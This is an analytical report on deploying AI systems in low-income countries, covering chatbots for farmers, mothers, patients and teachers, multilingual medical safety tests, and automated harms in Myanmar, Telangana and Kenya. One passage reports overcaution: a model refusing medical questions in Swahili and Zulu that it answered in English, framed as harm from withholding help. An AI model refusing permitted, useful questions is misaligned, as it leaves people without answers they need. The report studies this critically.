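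It is hard to predict how much AI Consult would help in a rural public clinic. Agweyu and colleagues think it could do more good in places with lower standards, because there are more mistakes to correct. Amplification suggests the opposite, since an alert that recommends a blood test is useless where there is no laboratory. A trial could test these predictions by giving some understaffed clinics the AI, some an extra nurse, some both and some neither. The AI should help mainly in clinics that also got the nurse if amplification is right, but at least as much in clinics that didn't if AI can substitute for missing expertise. Deaths and treatment failures are rare, so the trial would need a more common outcome, such as the share of pregnant women with danger signs whose blood pressure staff measured.

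## Studies of deployed AI systems: how teams fit them to their users

Penda's engineers had to stop AI Consult from recommending tests that Penda's clinics did not offer. Such adjustments are a large part of bringing AI into a low-income setting, but trial reports seldom describe them in much detail. Varuvel Dennison and colleagues interviewed ten AI developers and seven specialists in health, farming, education or law who do this work. Together they had worked on eight services, which covered 18 languages and ran in India, Bangladesh, Colombia, Kenya, Ethiopia, Nigeria and Ghana.

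### What the teams had to adjust

Varuvel Dennison and colleagues group the teams' problems under six factors: language, institution, safety, task, end-user demography (who the users are) and domain (the subject of the service).

Models made errors even in languages they supposedly supported. FarmerChat, a chatbot with about 15,000 users in India, Kenya, Ethiopia and Nigeria, takes spoken questions. About a fifth of the vocabulary its users need is agricultural, and if the software transcribes *masoor* (red lentils) as "mushroom", the farmer will get advice about the wrong crop. The team therefore tests each new speech-recognition model on recordings of its own users and penalises mistakes in the names of crops, pests and diseases. Testing can't help when there is no suitable model, and most models do not support Oromo, one of the two Ethiopian languages FarmerChat works in.

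The institutional factor covers the rules and habits of the organisations that users belong to. Shiksha Copilot writes lesson plans for about 1,100 Indian teachers, who must submit their plans to supervisors in a format set by the state. A specialist on the project said teachers would not consider a plan in any other format, however good it was. Institutions also affect trust. PROMPTS, the text-message service for pregnant women and new mothers, launches only after a county government has signed an agreement, and it carries the county's name. When FarmerChat advertised on Facebook, many farmers assumed it was a scam because it was free.

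PROMPTS needed software that could recognise emergencies in text messages. Ready-made programs failed because women mix local languages with English, so people labelled about 100,000 real messages by hand to train a new one. The teams had less time for subtler harms, and Varuvel Dennison and colleagues report that the teams gave no attention to biases of culture, caste and identity.

ReadAI (a pseudonym) is a service that counts the mistakes children make when reading aloud. Ordinary speech recognition uses context to guess what a speaker meant, so it would correct those mistakes. The developers therefore made the software rely more on the sound itself. They first recorded children with noise-cancelling microphones, but the resulting model did badly in the noisy places where the reading tests happen, so they had to collect new recordings.

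Differences between users and domains matter too. PROMPTS uses text messages so that women with basic phones pay nothing for data. Women who used FarmerChat often described farm machinery in everyday words, while men used technical terms, so a system tuned mainly on men's questions would probably understand women less well. Specialists on VetBot, the veterinary chatbot, noticed that it gave treatments for goats when farmers asked about lambs. The Tamil term for lamb, *semmari aadu*, contains the word for goat, *aadu*.

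### From a patient's question to an answer

CataractBot answers questions from people having eye surgery in India, and had about 2,000 users at the time of the study. A patient might record a question in Kannada about whether she can eat a certain local dish after her operation. The software transcribes her recording and translates it. It removes her name and other identifying details before passing the question to a language model, but keeps her age and sex because they can affect the answer.

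The software then retrieves relevant passages from a collection of material that medical experts have approved and gives them to the language model, which writes an answer based on them. Diets differ from region to region, so the search has to find the passage for the patient's region. The software translates the answer back into Kannada, and a doctor checks it before the patient receives it. A badge on the message shows that a doctor has approved it. If the collection contains no answer, the question goes to the doctor in charge of her care.

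Local vocabulary can make this process fail at the first step, because a search cannot find a dish whose name the software does not recognise. FarmerChat's team dealt with a similar problem in Bihar by listing the Bhojpuri words that farmers use in place of Hindi ones. The software converts these words to Hindi, which the models handle much better, so the team does not have to train a Bhojpuri model. VetBot's developers, who had less money, added dialect words for symptoms such as fever to the model's instructions, but the list kept growing, and they eventually asked farmers to use standard Tamil.

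CataractBot's patients accepted the wait for expert review because they expected doctors to be busy. The doctors were already answering patients in WhatsApp groups, so the chatbot reduced their existing work. ASHABot, the chatbot for Indian community health workers, sent questions it could not answer to several local experts and combined their replies. This worked less well because health workers usually need an answer while the patient is still there. The experts had other duties and often replied too late, so some patients left without any guidance.

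PROMPTS passes medical questions to a staffed help desk, and a language model answers routine ones. If a woman texted that her feet were swollen, the software would classify her question as medical and send it to the desk. A second AI model checks the language model's answers before they go out. In a new language such as Hausa, help-desk staff also read the answers until the developers trust the model. PROMPTS receives nearly 12,000 questions a day. The AI handles about 80% of them, and people answer the other 2,400 or so. If each of those took five minutes, the desk would need 25 people a day, each working an eight-hour shift.

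### How much depended on human labour

Varuvel Dennison and colleagues mainly conclude that human resources were more critical to safe and effective services than technical expertise alone. The services needed a lot of human work. ReadAI's parent organisation collected about 2,500 hours of speech from 180,000 children, and 2,900 volunteers helped label it. Shiksha Copilot's teachers have to review about 800 lesson plans for each of six grades, or 4,800 per state, and repeat the review whenever the curriculum changes. One of the project's specialists thought this threatened its long-term future.

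The study is good evidence of what the teams did, but much weaker evidence of whether their work helped anyone. The researchers interviewed builders and experts, but no farmers, patients or mothers. People who have spent years curating material and checking answers are likely to think such work matters. Two of the four researchers had helped develop CataractBot, ASHABot and Shiksha Copilot, though neither was interviewed, and a colleague with few ties to the interviewees asked the questions. The interviewees then checked a summary of their own project, which would catch factual errors but not a flattering view they all shared.

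All eight services had reached real users, which is unusual. *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research* (Majumdar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that 72% of such projects never leave research and development. *Multilinguality at the Edge* (2026), a survey of work on language models for the Global South, found a deployment in only 36 of 232 papers. If the abandoned projects had put in as much human labour, labour would not explain why these eight reached users. Majumdar and colleagues' interviews with 26 researchers, most of them at universities in rich countries, suggest that many projects lack that labour. A doctoral student can spend months on the engineering that a deployment needs and have nothing to publish from it.

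Better technology replaced some of the labour. The PROMPTS team trained its own model because existing ones performed poorly in its users' languages, and commercial models later outperformed its Swahili version. One of the developers did not regret the effort, because waiting a year for better models might have left hundreds of thousands of mothers without answers. But people still had to sign agreements with counties and take responsibility for women with danger signs. Teams should probably expect work to compensate for models' weak language skills to become obsolete, but budget permanently for people who know the local facts and can act on them.

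### Eye photographs in Thailand

Thailand has about 200 retinal specialists for some 4.5 million people with diabetes, which can damage the retina and cause blindness. Google developed software that detects the damage in photographs. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses who used the software at 11 clinics.

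Okolo (2020), in *AI in the "Real World"*, explains that Google had trained the software on high-quality images, and it could not handle poorer ones from clinics that lacked suitable rooms for photography. Nurses who already had too many patients retook photographs until one was good enough, which made visits longer. Slow internet connections made the problem worse. A false alarm could also cause a patient days of worry and require time off work to visit a more distant clinic.

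The developers had assumed that clinics would produce photographs like those in the training data. Google's researchers did some fieldwork before the launch, but Okolo argues that nurses and patients should have had a say during the software's development. A silent trial would have exposed the problem cheaply. Nurses could have taken photographs as usual for two weeks, and an engineer could have run them through the software later and counted how many it rejected, without keeping any patient waiting.

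The software was good at reading the photographs it could use. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a larger study in Thailand's national screening programme, reports that it was 94.7% accurate at detecting sight-threatening disease. Specialists checked every image as a precaution. Nearly a third of the patients (2,412 of 7,651) were referred because of eye disease, an unreadable photograph or poor eyesight, so a clinic also has to know whether specialists can see everyone referred and whether those patients can afford the journey.

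### X-ray software in Zambia

CAD4TB gives each chest X-ray a score for signs of tuberculosis. According to an article by Raj Kumar in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, a first attempt in Zambia to run it on remote servers failed because there wasn't enough bandwidth, and the project switched to an offline version. Kumar doesn't say when or where in Zambia this happened. Stop TB Partnership's *Screening and Triage for TB using Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) Technology* describes what may be a different project, which began at two health facilities in Lusaka in 2020. Staff there used remote servers when they had a connection and a local computer when they didn't. Lost connections delayed uploads, and some scores were missing from the records.

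In Kumar's account, the mistake was to assume that a clinic with an internet connection could upload large files all day. If an X-ray is 20 megabytes and the connection sends 1 megabit a second, each image takes 160 seconds to upload. At that rate, sending one image for each of 90 patients, the daily average in a similar project in Nigeria, would take four hours. Uploading a day's worth of test images from each clinic during working hours would have revealed the problem.

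Working offline also has drawbacks. In *Early user perspectives on using computer-aided detection software*, Creswell, Vo and colleagues (2023), one of whom is a researcher from the Lusaka project, warn that offline versions often need expensive laptops and fall behind when images arrive too quickly. A connection also lets specialists elsewhere look at difficult X-rays, which clinicians in Lusaka valued, according to Stop TB Partnership's *Closing the Gap on Childhood TB in Zambia*. The mixed arrangement used in Lusaka may be best, with a rule for filling in missing scores later.

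Equipment was a weak point, as well as bandwidth. The laptop supplied with the Lusaka project's X-ray machine crashed during the installation of Google Chrome, and the team had to send all the equipment to Japan for recalibration.

### Teachers in Sierra Leone

TheTeacher.AI was a WhatsApp chatbot, based on GPT-3.5, that helped teachers plan lessons. *Are LLMs Useful in the Poorest Schools* (Choi, Garrod and colleagues, 2023) describes an hour-long introduction that the team gave to 1,000 primary teachers in April 2023. Many had a flat battery or no mobile data, and some needed help to add a contact to WhatsApp. About 500 had WhatsApp numbers, and 131 had tried the chatbot by July.

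Teachers who did try the chatbot often asked questions as broad as "how can I teach maths?" or typed keywords, as in a search engine. Those who knew less about the subject or about teaching methods found it harder to ask for anything more specific. That school year, 193 people used the chatbot, including teachers at schools run by a local charity. Half of them sent no more than 11 questions, and Choi and colleagues estimate that 5–10% used it often. This fits Toyama's amplification thesis, since teachers needed some skill to get a useful answer.

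The designers had chosen WhatsApp partly because many teachers knew it, but knowing WhatsApp was not enough to use the chatbot. ASHABot's team made the same mistake. It assumed that health workers who used WhatsApp would need no training, and now trains them in each new district. Either team could have learned this in an afternoon by asking a dozen people to solve a real problem with the chatbot on their own phones while someone watched without helping.

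Choi and colleagues did catch another wrong assumption without fieldwork. They asked the unadapted model for 40 lesson plans on climate change, and 40% of them relied on digital whiteboards, PowerPoint or online resources. After they instructed the model not to assume such equipment, whiteboards and PowerPoint disappeared from the plans.

Later training sheets, reproduced in *Could AI Leapfrog the Web* (2025), suggested that teachers supply the missing context by starting with "I am a class 3 teacher in Sierra Leone" and asking for activities that need little or no money. In a pilot in Cameroon, using a familiar app also had limited benefits. *Teacher Professional Development on WhatsApp and LLMs* (Cannanure, Yinkfu and colleagues, 2026) reports that teachers rated a WhatsApp chatbot as more usable than an online form but about equally easy to learn. Poor connections, the cost of data and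 the need for both English and French remained obstacles.

### Four health chatbots in Peru, Kenya and Nigeria

*Lessons from the Frontier* (Wouabe, Handigol and Vickers, 2025) reviews four pilots that the Frontier Technologies Hub, an innovation programme, has supported since 2016. Each pilot's design relied on an assumption that proved at least partly wrong, though none of the pilots failed outright.

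| Chatbot | Assumption behind the design | What happened | A check before launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nena: sexual health, Kenya | Young people would act on a referral to a clinic | It sent 1,119 referrals, and the team recorded no visits | Give the first 50 people a code and have the clinic count the codes |
| HelpMum: child vaccination, Nigeria | Parents could read English, an official language | Many of the intended users could not read it well enough | Ask parents to read a message aloud and explain it |
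| Avatr: care after breast-cancer surgery, Peru | Patients with a phone and data could use the chatbot | Several lacked the skills, and two relied on carers | Watch patients try it on their own phones |
| Kem: general wellbeing, Nigeria | People would follow long, technical answers | Users struggled until the team made the answers shorter and plainer | Show a few users short and long versions |

Before a wider launch, the Nigerian vaccination team showed a prototype to about 25 people in Lagos, who also pointed out that it said too little about side effects, one of their main worries about vaccines. Avatr asked patients each day how much pain they felt, and the doctors learned from the answers that pain lasted longer after surgery than they had assumed. Avatr's team wanted to reach the most vulnerable patients, but it never secured a partnership with a public hospital and found no adequate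 model for Quechua or Aymara, which many rural Peruvians speak.

Nena's team was good at learning what people wanted. In focus groups, students had told the team that they lacked trustworthy information about sexual pleasure. When the chatbot included this information, 49% of users came back, compared with 27% when it covered only health. The team did not randomly assign users to the two versions, so other changes may explain some of the difference. The team also had no way to track the people it referred, so it could not tell whether any of them had reached a clinic.

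Frontier Tech Hub's *From scripts to systems* concludes from these pilots that chatbots succeed when they are part of trusted systems and refer people clearly to someone who can help. This advice is sensible but incomplete. Nena did refer people clearly, but the clinic also had to be expecting them, and somebody had to check that they arrived.

### Practices these studies support

Testing with real users, on their own phones and connections, is the best-supported practice. Teams in Thailand, Zambia, India and Sierra Leone all ran into problems that a few days on site would probably have revealed, and the Nigerian focus groups did reveal some. Nobody has compared projects that tested this way with projects that didn't, but the tests are cheap and the argument for them rests on more than one organisation's account. Heeks's design-reality gap gives teams a list of things to check.

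The case for training users is also fairly strong. Use of TheTeacher.AI rose sharply after training sessions and then settled at a lower level, while AI Consult achieved little until Penda coached its staff. Neither team tested training separately, so some of the gains may have come from enthusiasm or reminders. A project that can't train all its users at once could easily measure the effect of training by choosing at random who gets trained first.

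The evidence for handing difficult questions to a person is more limited. This approach worked at PROMPTS, which paid people to answer, and at CataractBot, whose doctors already answered questions. It often failed at ASHABot, which gave the job to people busy with other work. The three services differ in many other ways, and most judgments of what worked come from their builders. A team can at least measure how long people wait for a reply and how many get none.

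The evidence for vetted material and local word lists is different, and comes from specific errors that experts found and corrected. When Rajasthan began paying families who had a baby girl, ASHABot could not answer questions about the scheme until specialists noticed the gap and added the information to the approved material. Such cases show that the material needs constant updating, but not how often users still get a wrong answer. To measure this, experts would have to grade a random sample of ordinary conversations, including those nobody complained about.

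Having experts review answers before they are sent is probably the safest practice and the hardest to evaluate. The interviews don't include a count of the errors reviewers caught or missed, and a tired doctor might approve an answer that is well written but wrong. A team could measure how many errors doctors catch by adding a few deliberately wrong answers to their queue, then stopping any they approve from reaching patients.

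Of the practices that builders recommend, working through a government or another trusted institution has the weakest evidence relative to how strongly they recommend it. PROMPTS grew with the help of county agreements, while VetBot relied on volunteers and stayed small. But governments that sign agreements may also have better clinics and more staff, so this existing capacity may explain some of the success attributed to the partnership. allAfrica's *AI Chatbots Can Boost Public Health in Africa* reports on a review of language tools for public health on the continent, which found only one working system with a measurable effect on health, a Facebook Messenger chatbot for people in Kenya and Nigeria.

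## Safety consequences: harms on record and tests in low-resource languages

Most of the wrong assumptions in these deployments wasted people's time or left a service unused. A wrong assumption can also injure someone, usually through a series of ordinary events. Suppose the labelers behind a pregnancy chatbot preferred reassuring answers because they had always lived near a hospital. The chatbot tells a woman with swollen feet and a headache to rest at home, and no nurse is near enough to contradict it. The answer was kind and she has no reason to doubt it, so she doesn't complain. As a result, the developers change nothing and the chatbot gives the next woman the same answer.

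### How a mistake goes unnoticed

Each of these steps is more likely in a low-income setting. Developers and labelers mostly live elsewhere, and few speak the user's language well enough to notice bad advice. The user may have to travel for a day or lose a day's pay to get a second opinion. In the Penda trial, a trained clinical officer could stop the AI's occasional unsafe advice from reaching the patient, but someone who texts a health line alone has no such protection.

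Complaints are also rarer, because a woman may have to pay for the message, write in a language she reads poorly, or criticise the only clinic she can reach. Where treatment often fails anyway, a family may never connect a death with a chatbot's advice. A model also repeats its mistake to everyone who asks, perhaps in several countries, whereas a nurse with a mistaken belief misleads only her own patients.

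Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to ten people a day in each of two places. If one in 20 of those people complains in the first place, developers will receive the first complaint after about 20 people, or two days, on average. If one in 1,000 complains in the second, the first complaint will come after about 1,000 people, or more than three months. The chatbot is equally inaccurate in both places, but it endangers 50 times as many people in the second before the developers hear of the problem.

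### Medical answers in different languages

Developers could find many of these errors before launch by testing models in the languages people will use. *HealMed* (2026) tested 14 models in nine languages, including Swahili and Zulu, with 1,000 questions per language prepared by 23 doctors and other medical experts. *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 questions about malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis in English and in Hausa, which tens of millions of people speak in northern Nigeria and the Sahel. *AI Chatbots as a source of Ramadan medication management advice* compared English and Arabic answers about how people with diabetes should take their medicines during the fast.

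| Subject and measure | Models | Answers per language | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General medicine: overall score below 3 out of 5 | 10, of which 8 are downloadable | 400 per model | 10.3% | Swahili 47.2%, Zulu 59.7% |
| Malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis: harmful answers | 5 small downloadable models | 60 in total | 5% | Hausa 25% or 38% |
| Diabetes medicines in Ramadan: harmful answers or answers that contradict guidelines | ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini | 138 in total | 8.0% | Arabic 13.8% |

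An AI judge assigned the *HealMed* scores in the table. Much of the problem was poor language. Half of the Swahili answers and 64% of the Zulu ones contained wrong medical terms. The judge gave one of the two lowest safety scores to 16.6% of the Swahili answers and 22.5% of the Zulu ones. These figures are averages across models that differed widely. On questions with fixed answers, the five commercial hosted models were right 79–84% of the time across Thai, Swahili and Zulu, while none of the others exceeded 60%, including three with extra medical training.

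Gabriel and colleagues tested five small models that a clinic can run without the internet. One question described a tuberculosis patient who feels well after two months and asks whether treatment can stop. The correct answer is no, because the standard course lasts six months and stopping early promotes drug resistance. On a scale from -1 (harmful) to 2 (correct), the models averaged 1.57 in English and -0.03 in Hausa. One model answered a substantial minority of the Hausa questions in Swahili, an unrelated language.

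The table gives two harm rates for Hausa because one grader counted garbled answers as harmful and the other usually did not. Gabriel and colleagues then counted garbled answers as harmful only in an emergency, when the patient needed to be told to go to hospital, which gave the 25% figure. Fluent wrong answers are probably more dangerous in practice, because a patient can see that a garbled answer is useless but has no way to tell that a fluent one is wrong.

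They also report that a large hosted model gave no harmful answers in either language, and conclude that the problem lies in the small models, not in Hausa. Their own evidence for this is very weak, because service errors removed most of the large model's answers. The published totals imply that only eight remained, four in each language, apparently all about tuberculosis. Even a model that gave harmful answers 25% of the time would give none in four tries about 32% of the time. *HealMed* provides much better evidence for the same conclusion, though not for Hausa. A health service that keeps a small downloaded model as an emergency backup should therefore test that exact model in the local language, because good results in English are weak evidence of how it will perform in that language.

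The Ramadan study suggests that not every gap between languages is large. The difference it found between Arabic and English could be due to chance, and ChatGPT gave more harmful answers in English than in Arabic. Safeguards against harmful requests are weaker in some languages, including Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, according to *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026).

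### What translated tests miss

Most tests in low-resource languages start as English questions, and translation can change the result. In *HealMed*, experts rated the machine translations above 4.7 out of 5 for accuracy on average, then corrected them. The corrections changed models' accuracy by an average of 3.8 percentage points in Swahili and 5.8 in Zulu, in either direction. On open questions, the AI judge usually gave lower scores after the corrections, possibly because it had scored answers higher when they followed the literal wording of a machine translation. A company that relied on machine translation could therefore overestimate its chatbot's safety.

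Even a correctly translated safety test can miss local risks that the English original did not cover. Gabriel and colleagues wrote their questions around Nigerian treatment guidelines and included one on whether a traditional remedy was enough. But one of their Hausa questions mistakenly used *agbo*, a Yoruba word for a herbal preparation, which seems to have confused the models. *MedErrBench* (2026) found that translated medical records did not capture the expressions and mistakes typical of Arabic ones. Automatic grading can add to the problem. *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety test for South Asian languages, warns that its AI grader may miss harms specific to a culture.

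Some governments have started to contribute tests in their own languages. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) notes that Kenya's AI safety institute supplied the Kiswahili part of a joint international exercise. The exercise covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, but not medical advice. A health ministry could make a more relevant test from real messages to its help line, with the callers' consent and without their names, and ask local nurses to grade the answers.

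### Facebook in Myanmar

Tests can only estimate what might happen to users. Most recorded harm has come from older automated systems, which reached poor people on a large scale before chatbots did.

In 2017 Myanmar's army killed thousands of Rohingya, a Muslim minority, and drove hundreds of thousands into Bangladesh. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported the next year that Facebook had been useful to people who wanted to spread hate, in a country where, for most users, Facebook was the internet. The mission called the company's response "slow and ineffective".

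There is good evidence that Facebook was badly prepared. According to Gizmodo, the journalist Aela Callan raised the problem with the company in 2013 and 2014 and learned that it had one Burmese speaker, in Dublin, to review reported posts. A Rohingya user later told Amnesty International that he had reported a post as hate speech and Facebook had replied that the post did not break its rules. In *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024), the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar studied 43 Facebook pages from the second half of 2017 and examined the army's part in spreading hate speech.

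The size of Facebook's contribution to the violence is a matter of inference. The UN mission called for an independent study of that question and regretted that the company could not supply figures for Myanmar. On 19 November 2026 the International Court of Justice ruled that Myanmar had committed genocide, according to Human Rights Watch's *World Court Finds Myanmar Committed Rohingya Genocide* (2026). LiveLaw's *Myanmar Committed Genocide Against Rohingyas* (2026) reports that the court held that decades of discrimination and hate speech contributed to the genocidal acts, but the case was against Myanmar, not Facebook.

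Facebook's ranking of posts is the part of this case closest to preference learning. It is plausible, but hard to prove, that the software treated a click on a hateful post as a sign that the user wanted more, when the click was only a reaction. The campaign group Human Rights Myanmar spent months trying to measure how much today's platforms amplify hateful posts, but gave up because the companies disclose too little data.

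Facebook commissioned a review from the non-profit BSR, which interviewed 60 people in Myanmar and concluded that the company had not done enough before 2018. Warofka (2018) accepted this on the company's behalf in *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar*. He wrote that Facebook had hired 99 reviewers who spoke the country's languages and that, of the hate speech it acted on, its software now found 63% before anyone reported it, up from 13% a year earlier. He also wrote that most people in Myanmar typed Burmese in a non-standard encoding, which made harmful posts harder for software to detect and for users to report. BSR added that Facebook alone could not solve problems rooted in the country's laws and ethnic tensions.

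Complaints to Facebook about hate speech in Myanmar still achieve little. Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026) tracked 232 hateful posts for a month, during which 132 disappeared. Researchers then reported the other 100 from ordinary accounts inside the country. Facebook removed three, took down 13 more on appeal, and left 84 up. The sample was not random, and posts that had survived a month were probably harder cases, so Facebook may handle typical complaints better. But many rejections arrived exactly 96 or 120 hours after the complaint, which makes the researchers suspect, without proof, that some complaints expired.

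### Ration cards in Telangana

Software in Myanmar failed to act on real threats, while different software in the Indian state of Telangana acted against people who had done nothing wrong. Since 2016 Telangana has used a system called Samagra Vedika to check who qualifies for subsidised food. It searches up to 30 government databases for records that seem to belong to the same person, and flags households that, for example, own a car. Names and addresses vary between databases, so the software scores how similar two records are and treats them as the same person's if the score is above a cut-off.

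Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India’s Telangana* (2024) reports that officials rejected an application for subsidised food from Bismillah Bee, a widow who peels garlic for a living, after the system mistook her husband, a rickshaw puller named Syed Ali, for a car owner named Syed Hyder Ali. The officials could have overruled the system if they gave reasons. When she found the car's real owner, they admitted the mistake but rejected her again, wrongly saying that her family earned too much. By January 2024 she had gone without subsidised food for more than seven years.

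Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million ration cards between 2014 and 2019. In April 2022, India's Supreme Court ordered officials to check cancelled cards in the field. By July, they had processed 205,734 applications and approved 15,471, or 7.5%. These approvals are the best evidence that many eligible households had lost their rations. They do not establish the software's error rate, because some cancellations happened before it existed, some families may have become eligible later, and people who had moved or given up never applied.

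The state says the software links a car or house to the wrong person in less than 5% of cases, and that it has corrected most of these errors. Even a low error rate can do great harm when most of the people checked are eligible. Suppose a million households have cards and 50,000 of them are ineligible because they own cars. If the software flags 95% of the car owners and 2% of everyone else, it will flag 47,500 households correctly and 19,000 by mistake. Almost 29% of the families who lose their food would be entitled to it.

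Officials can reduce such mistakes by raising the cut-off, but then more car owners keep their cards. Amnesty International (2024) argues that a government has an incentive to set the cut-off low if it bought the system to save money. This suspicion is reasonable, but no outsider knows what cut-off Telangana uses. Amnesty spent a year trying to audit the commercial software behind the system and gave up because access cost too much. Its maker, Posidex, did not answer Amnesty's letter.

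Jayesh Ranjan, the state's top information-technology official, replied that the old system of visits had depended on officials' discretion and led to corruption, and that field checks had found the new one very accurate. His argument has some weight, because corruption also takes food from the poor. But one excluded mother told the reporters that she bought subsidised rice from dealers who had diverted it, so the new system had not ended diversion. In January 2024 the state was using the same technology to issue new ration cards, according to The South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024).

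### Phone loans in Kenya

Kenyan lenders calculate scores from people's phone use to predict whether they will repay a loan. The scores don't measure whether the loan will help the borrower, who may repay by skipping meals or borrowing from somebody else. A lender can also profit while some of its borrowers default. If it charges 15% on a one-month loan and recovers nothing from defaulters, it breaks even, before other costs, when 13% of its borrowers default. Each of those defaulters may be blacklisted.

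Many Kenyans have struggled with debt. By 2017, credit bureaus had blacklisted 2.7 million people, according to Microfinance Gateway (2017). In a survey reported by CGAP's *Kenya's Digital Credit Revolution Five Years On*, 14% of digital borrowers were repaying more than one lender at once. The share of all borrowers who defaulted rose from 10.7% in 2021 to 16.6% in 2024, according to allAfrica's *Kenya*. Kim and Duvendack (2025) cite a much higher default rate from the 2021 survey, 50.9% among people with mobile banking loans. The two sources probably define default differently, so the higher figure should not be used as the default rate for all digital credit.

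None of this proves that automated scoring caused the debt. Incomes fell during the pandemic, the market was largely unregulated, and people already in difficulty are more likely to want a quick loan. A lender could test the effect by following applicants who scored just above and just below its cut-off. The two groups would be nearly identical except that only one got loans, so any later difference in debts, meals or income would probably come from the loans.

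The industry's replies focus on access and borrowers' behaviour. *Financial Health Report 2024*, from the mobile network trade body GSMA, examined over-indebtedness in five countries, including Kenya, but also listed consumers and informal businesses as beneficiaries of digital loans. The credit bureau TransUnion Kenya responded to the 2024 default figures by urging Kenyans, especially those under 35, to take action themselves. Borrowers cannot see how a lender scores them or what it knows about their other debts, although they can also be careless.

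### The cost of saying no

Withholding a useful system can also kill people or make them poorer. A chatbot that refuses to answer does similar harm on a smaller scale. In the *HealMed* test, GPT-4o refused none of the 400 open questions in English but six in Swahili and eight in Zulu.

Whether a health chatbot does more good than harm depends on what people would do without it. In an example with invented numbers, 1,000 pregnant women have danger signs. Without a chatbot, 400 of them would go to a clinic if they lived in a town, but only 40 would if they lived in a remote district. A good chatbot persuades 20% of the women who would not have gone to go, and wrongly reassures 5% of those who would have gone. A weak one persuades 10% and wrongly reassures 25%.

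| Place and chatbot | Extra women who go | Women it keeps at home | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town, good chatbot | 120 | 20 | 100 more |
| Town, weak chatbot | 60 | 100 | 40 fewer |
| Remote district, good chatbot | 192 | 2 | 190 more |
| Remote district, weak chatbot | 96 | 10 | 86 more |

In the remote district, even the weak chatbot gets more women to a clinic, so each year of delay means 86 fewer women seen. In the town, the same chatbot does more harm than good. A national decision to release or ban it would therefore be wrong in one of the two places.

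The example favors the chatbot by assuming that the clinic can treat the women who arrive and by comparing the chatbot with no service at all. A ministry could instead spend the money on a nurse who answers the phone, or on text messages that list the danger signs. The benefits are also less certain than sponsors tend to assume. AI Consult did not significantly reduce treatment failures, and the Kenyan business adviser cost weaker firms money. The argument that delay leads to deaths is therefore strongest for systems that have already helped similar people in a trial, and weak for untested ones.

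### Who should decide

Final approval to deploy a system should come from a body that neither runs it nor saves money from it. Companies know most about their models, but they gain from a launch and suffer little if a distant patient dies. A safety team abroad is biased towards caution, because people will blame it for a bad answer but not for a death that an answer could have prevented. A health ministry is the natural choice because it knows its clinics and answers to its citizens, but a government can also have a conflict of interest. Telangana's government both ran its system and was the main judge of its accuracy, and a court had to intervene before the ration cards were checked.

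That body would need to know how many people get help now and how often the exact model makes mistakes in the local language. Gabriel and colleagues propose a similar condition, that nobody should rely on a small model for clinical guidance unless it has passed a test in the language being used. People who will use the service should help decide which errors are tolerable, since women in the remote district might accept a risk that women in the town would refuse. Their representatives would have to meet without the project's staff, because politeness toward the staff could distort their answers.

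Amnesty recommends a stricter rule for welfare, under which a state must never deploy a system whose potential harm to human rights it cannot effectively prevent. This rule works fairly well for ration cards, because the state can keep supplying food while it checks a suspicious match. A full ration of 12 kilograms of rice saved Bee's household about 470 rupees ($5.60), so giving a car owner a few extra rations does much less harm than denying a qualifying family food for years. The rule works less well for a health line, because no medical service can prevent all harm and closing the line would also hurt people.

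### Reporting and redress

A complaint line has to work on the phones people own, cost them nothing, and accept voice messages in their languages. Staff also have to act on the complaints. In the earlier example, ten people received a dangerous answer each day, and one user in 1,000 complained. If staff accepted only 3% of complaints, as Facebook did with the first reports in Myanmar, about 33,000 people would get the answer over nine years before anyone corrected it.

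The UN mission asked social media companies in Myanmar to publish the number of complaints they receive, their average processing time and the number of posts they remove. It also asked for enough moderators who know the language and context, and an emergency warning system that involves local groups. Sri Lanka Brief's *OHCHR Myanmar report* reproduces these recommendations, most of which would suit a health chatbot. A report that a patient was told to stop taking tuberculosis drugs should reach a doctor the same day, and the doctor needs the power to stop the chatbot from giving that answer. Reports should also go to a regulator, so that operators of other services using the same model learn of the fault. Outages, including those that follow the end of a grant, should be recorded with these reports.

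Because so few users complain, operators also have to look for victims. Once a doctor confirms a dangerous answer, the developers can search the logs for everyone who received a similar one and have a nurse call them. This requires keeping messages and phone numbers, which creates a privacy risk, so operators should limit who can see them and delete them after a fixed period.

Redress means restoring what the person lost as well as correcting the software. A wrongly excluded family needs its card back and compensation for the missed food, and a borrower needs a corrected credit record. Telangana put the burden of proof on the families. Even after the Supreme Court told the state to check about 1.9 million cancelled cards, it received only 491,899 applications for checks, and officials had yet to process more than 286,000 of them by July 2022. The households behind the other 1.4 million or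 so cards had not applied, and officials could have found many of them by working from the list of cancelled cards and visiting the addresses.
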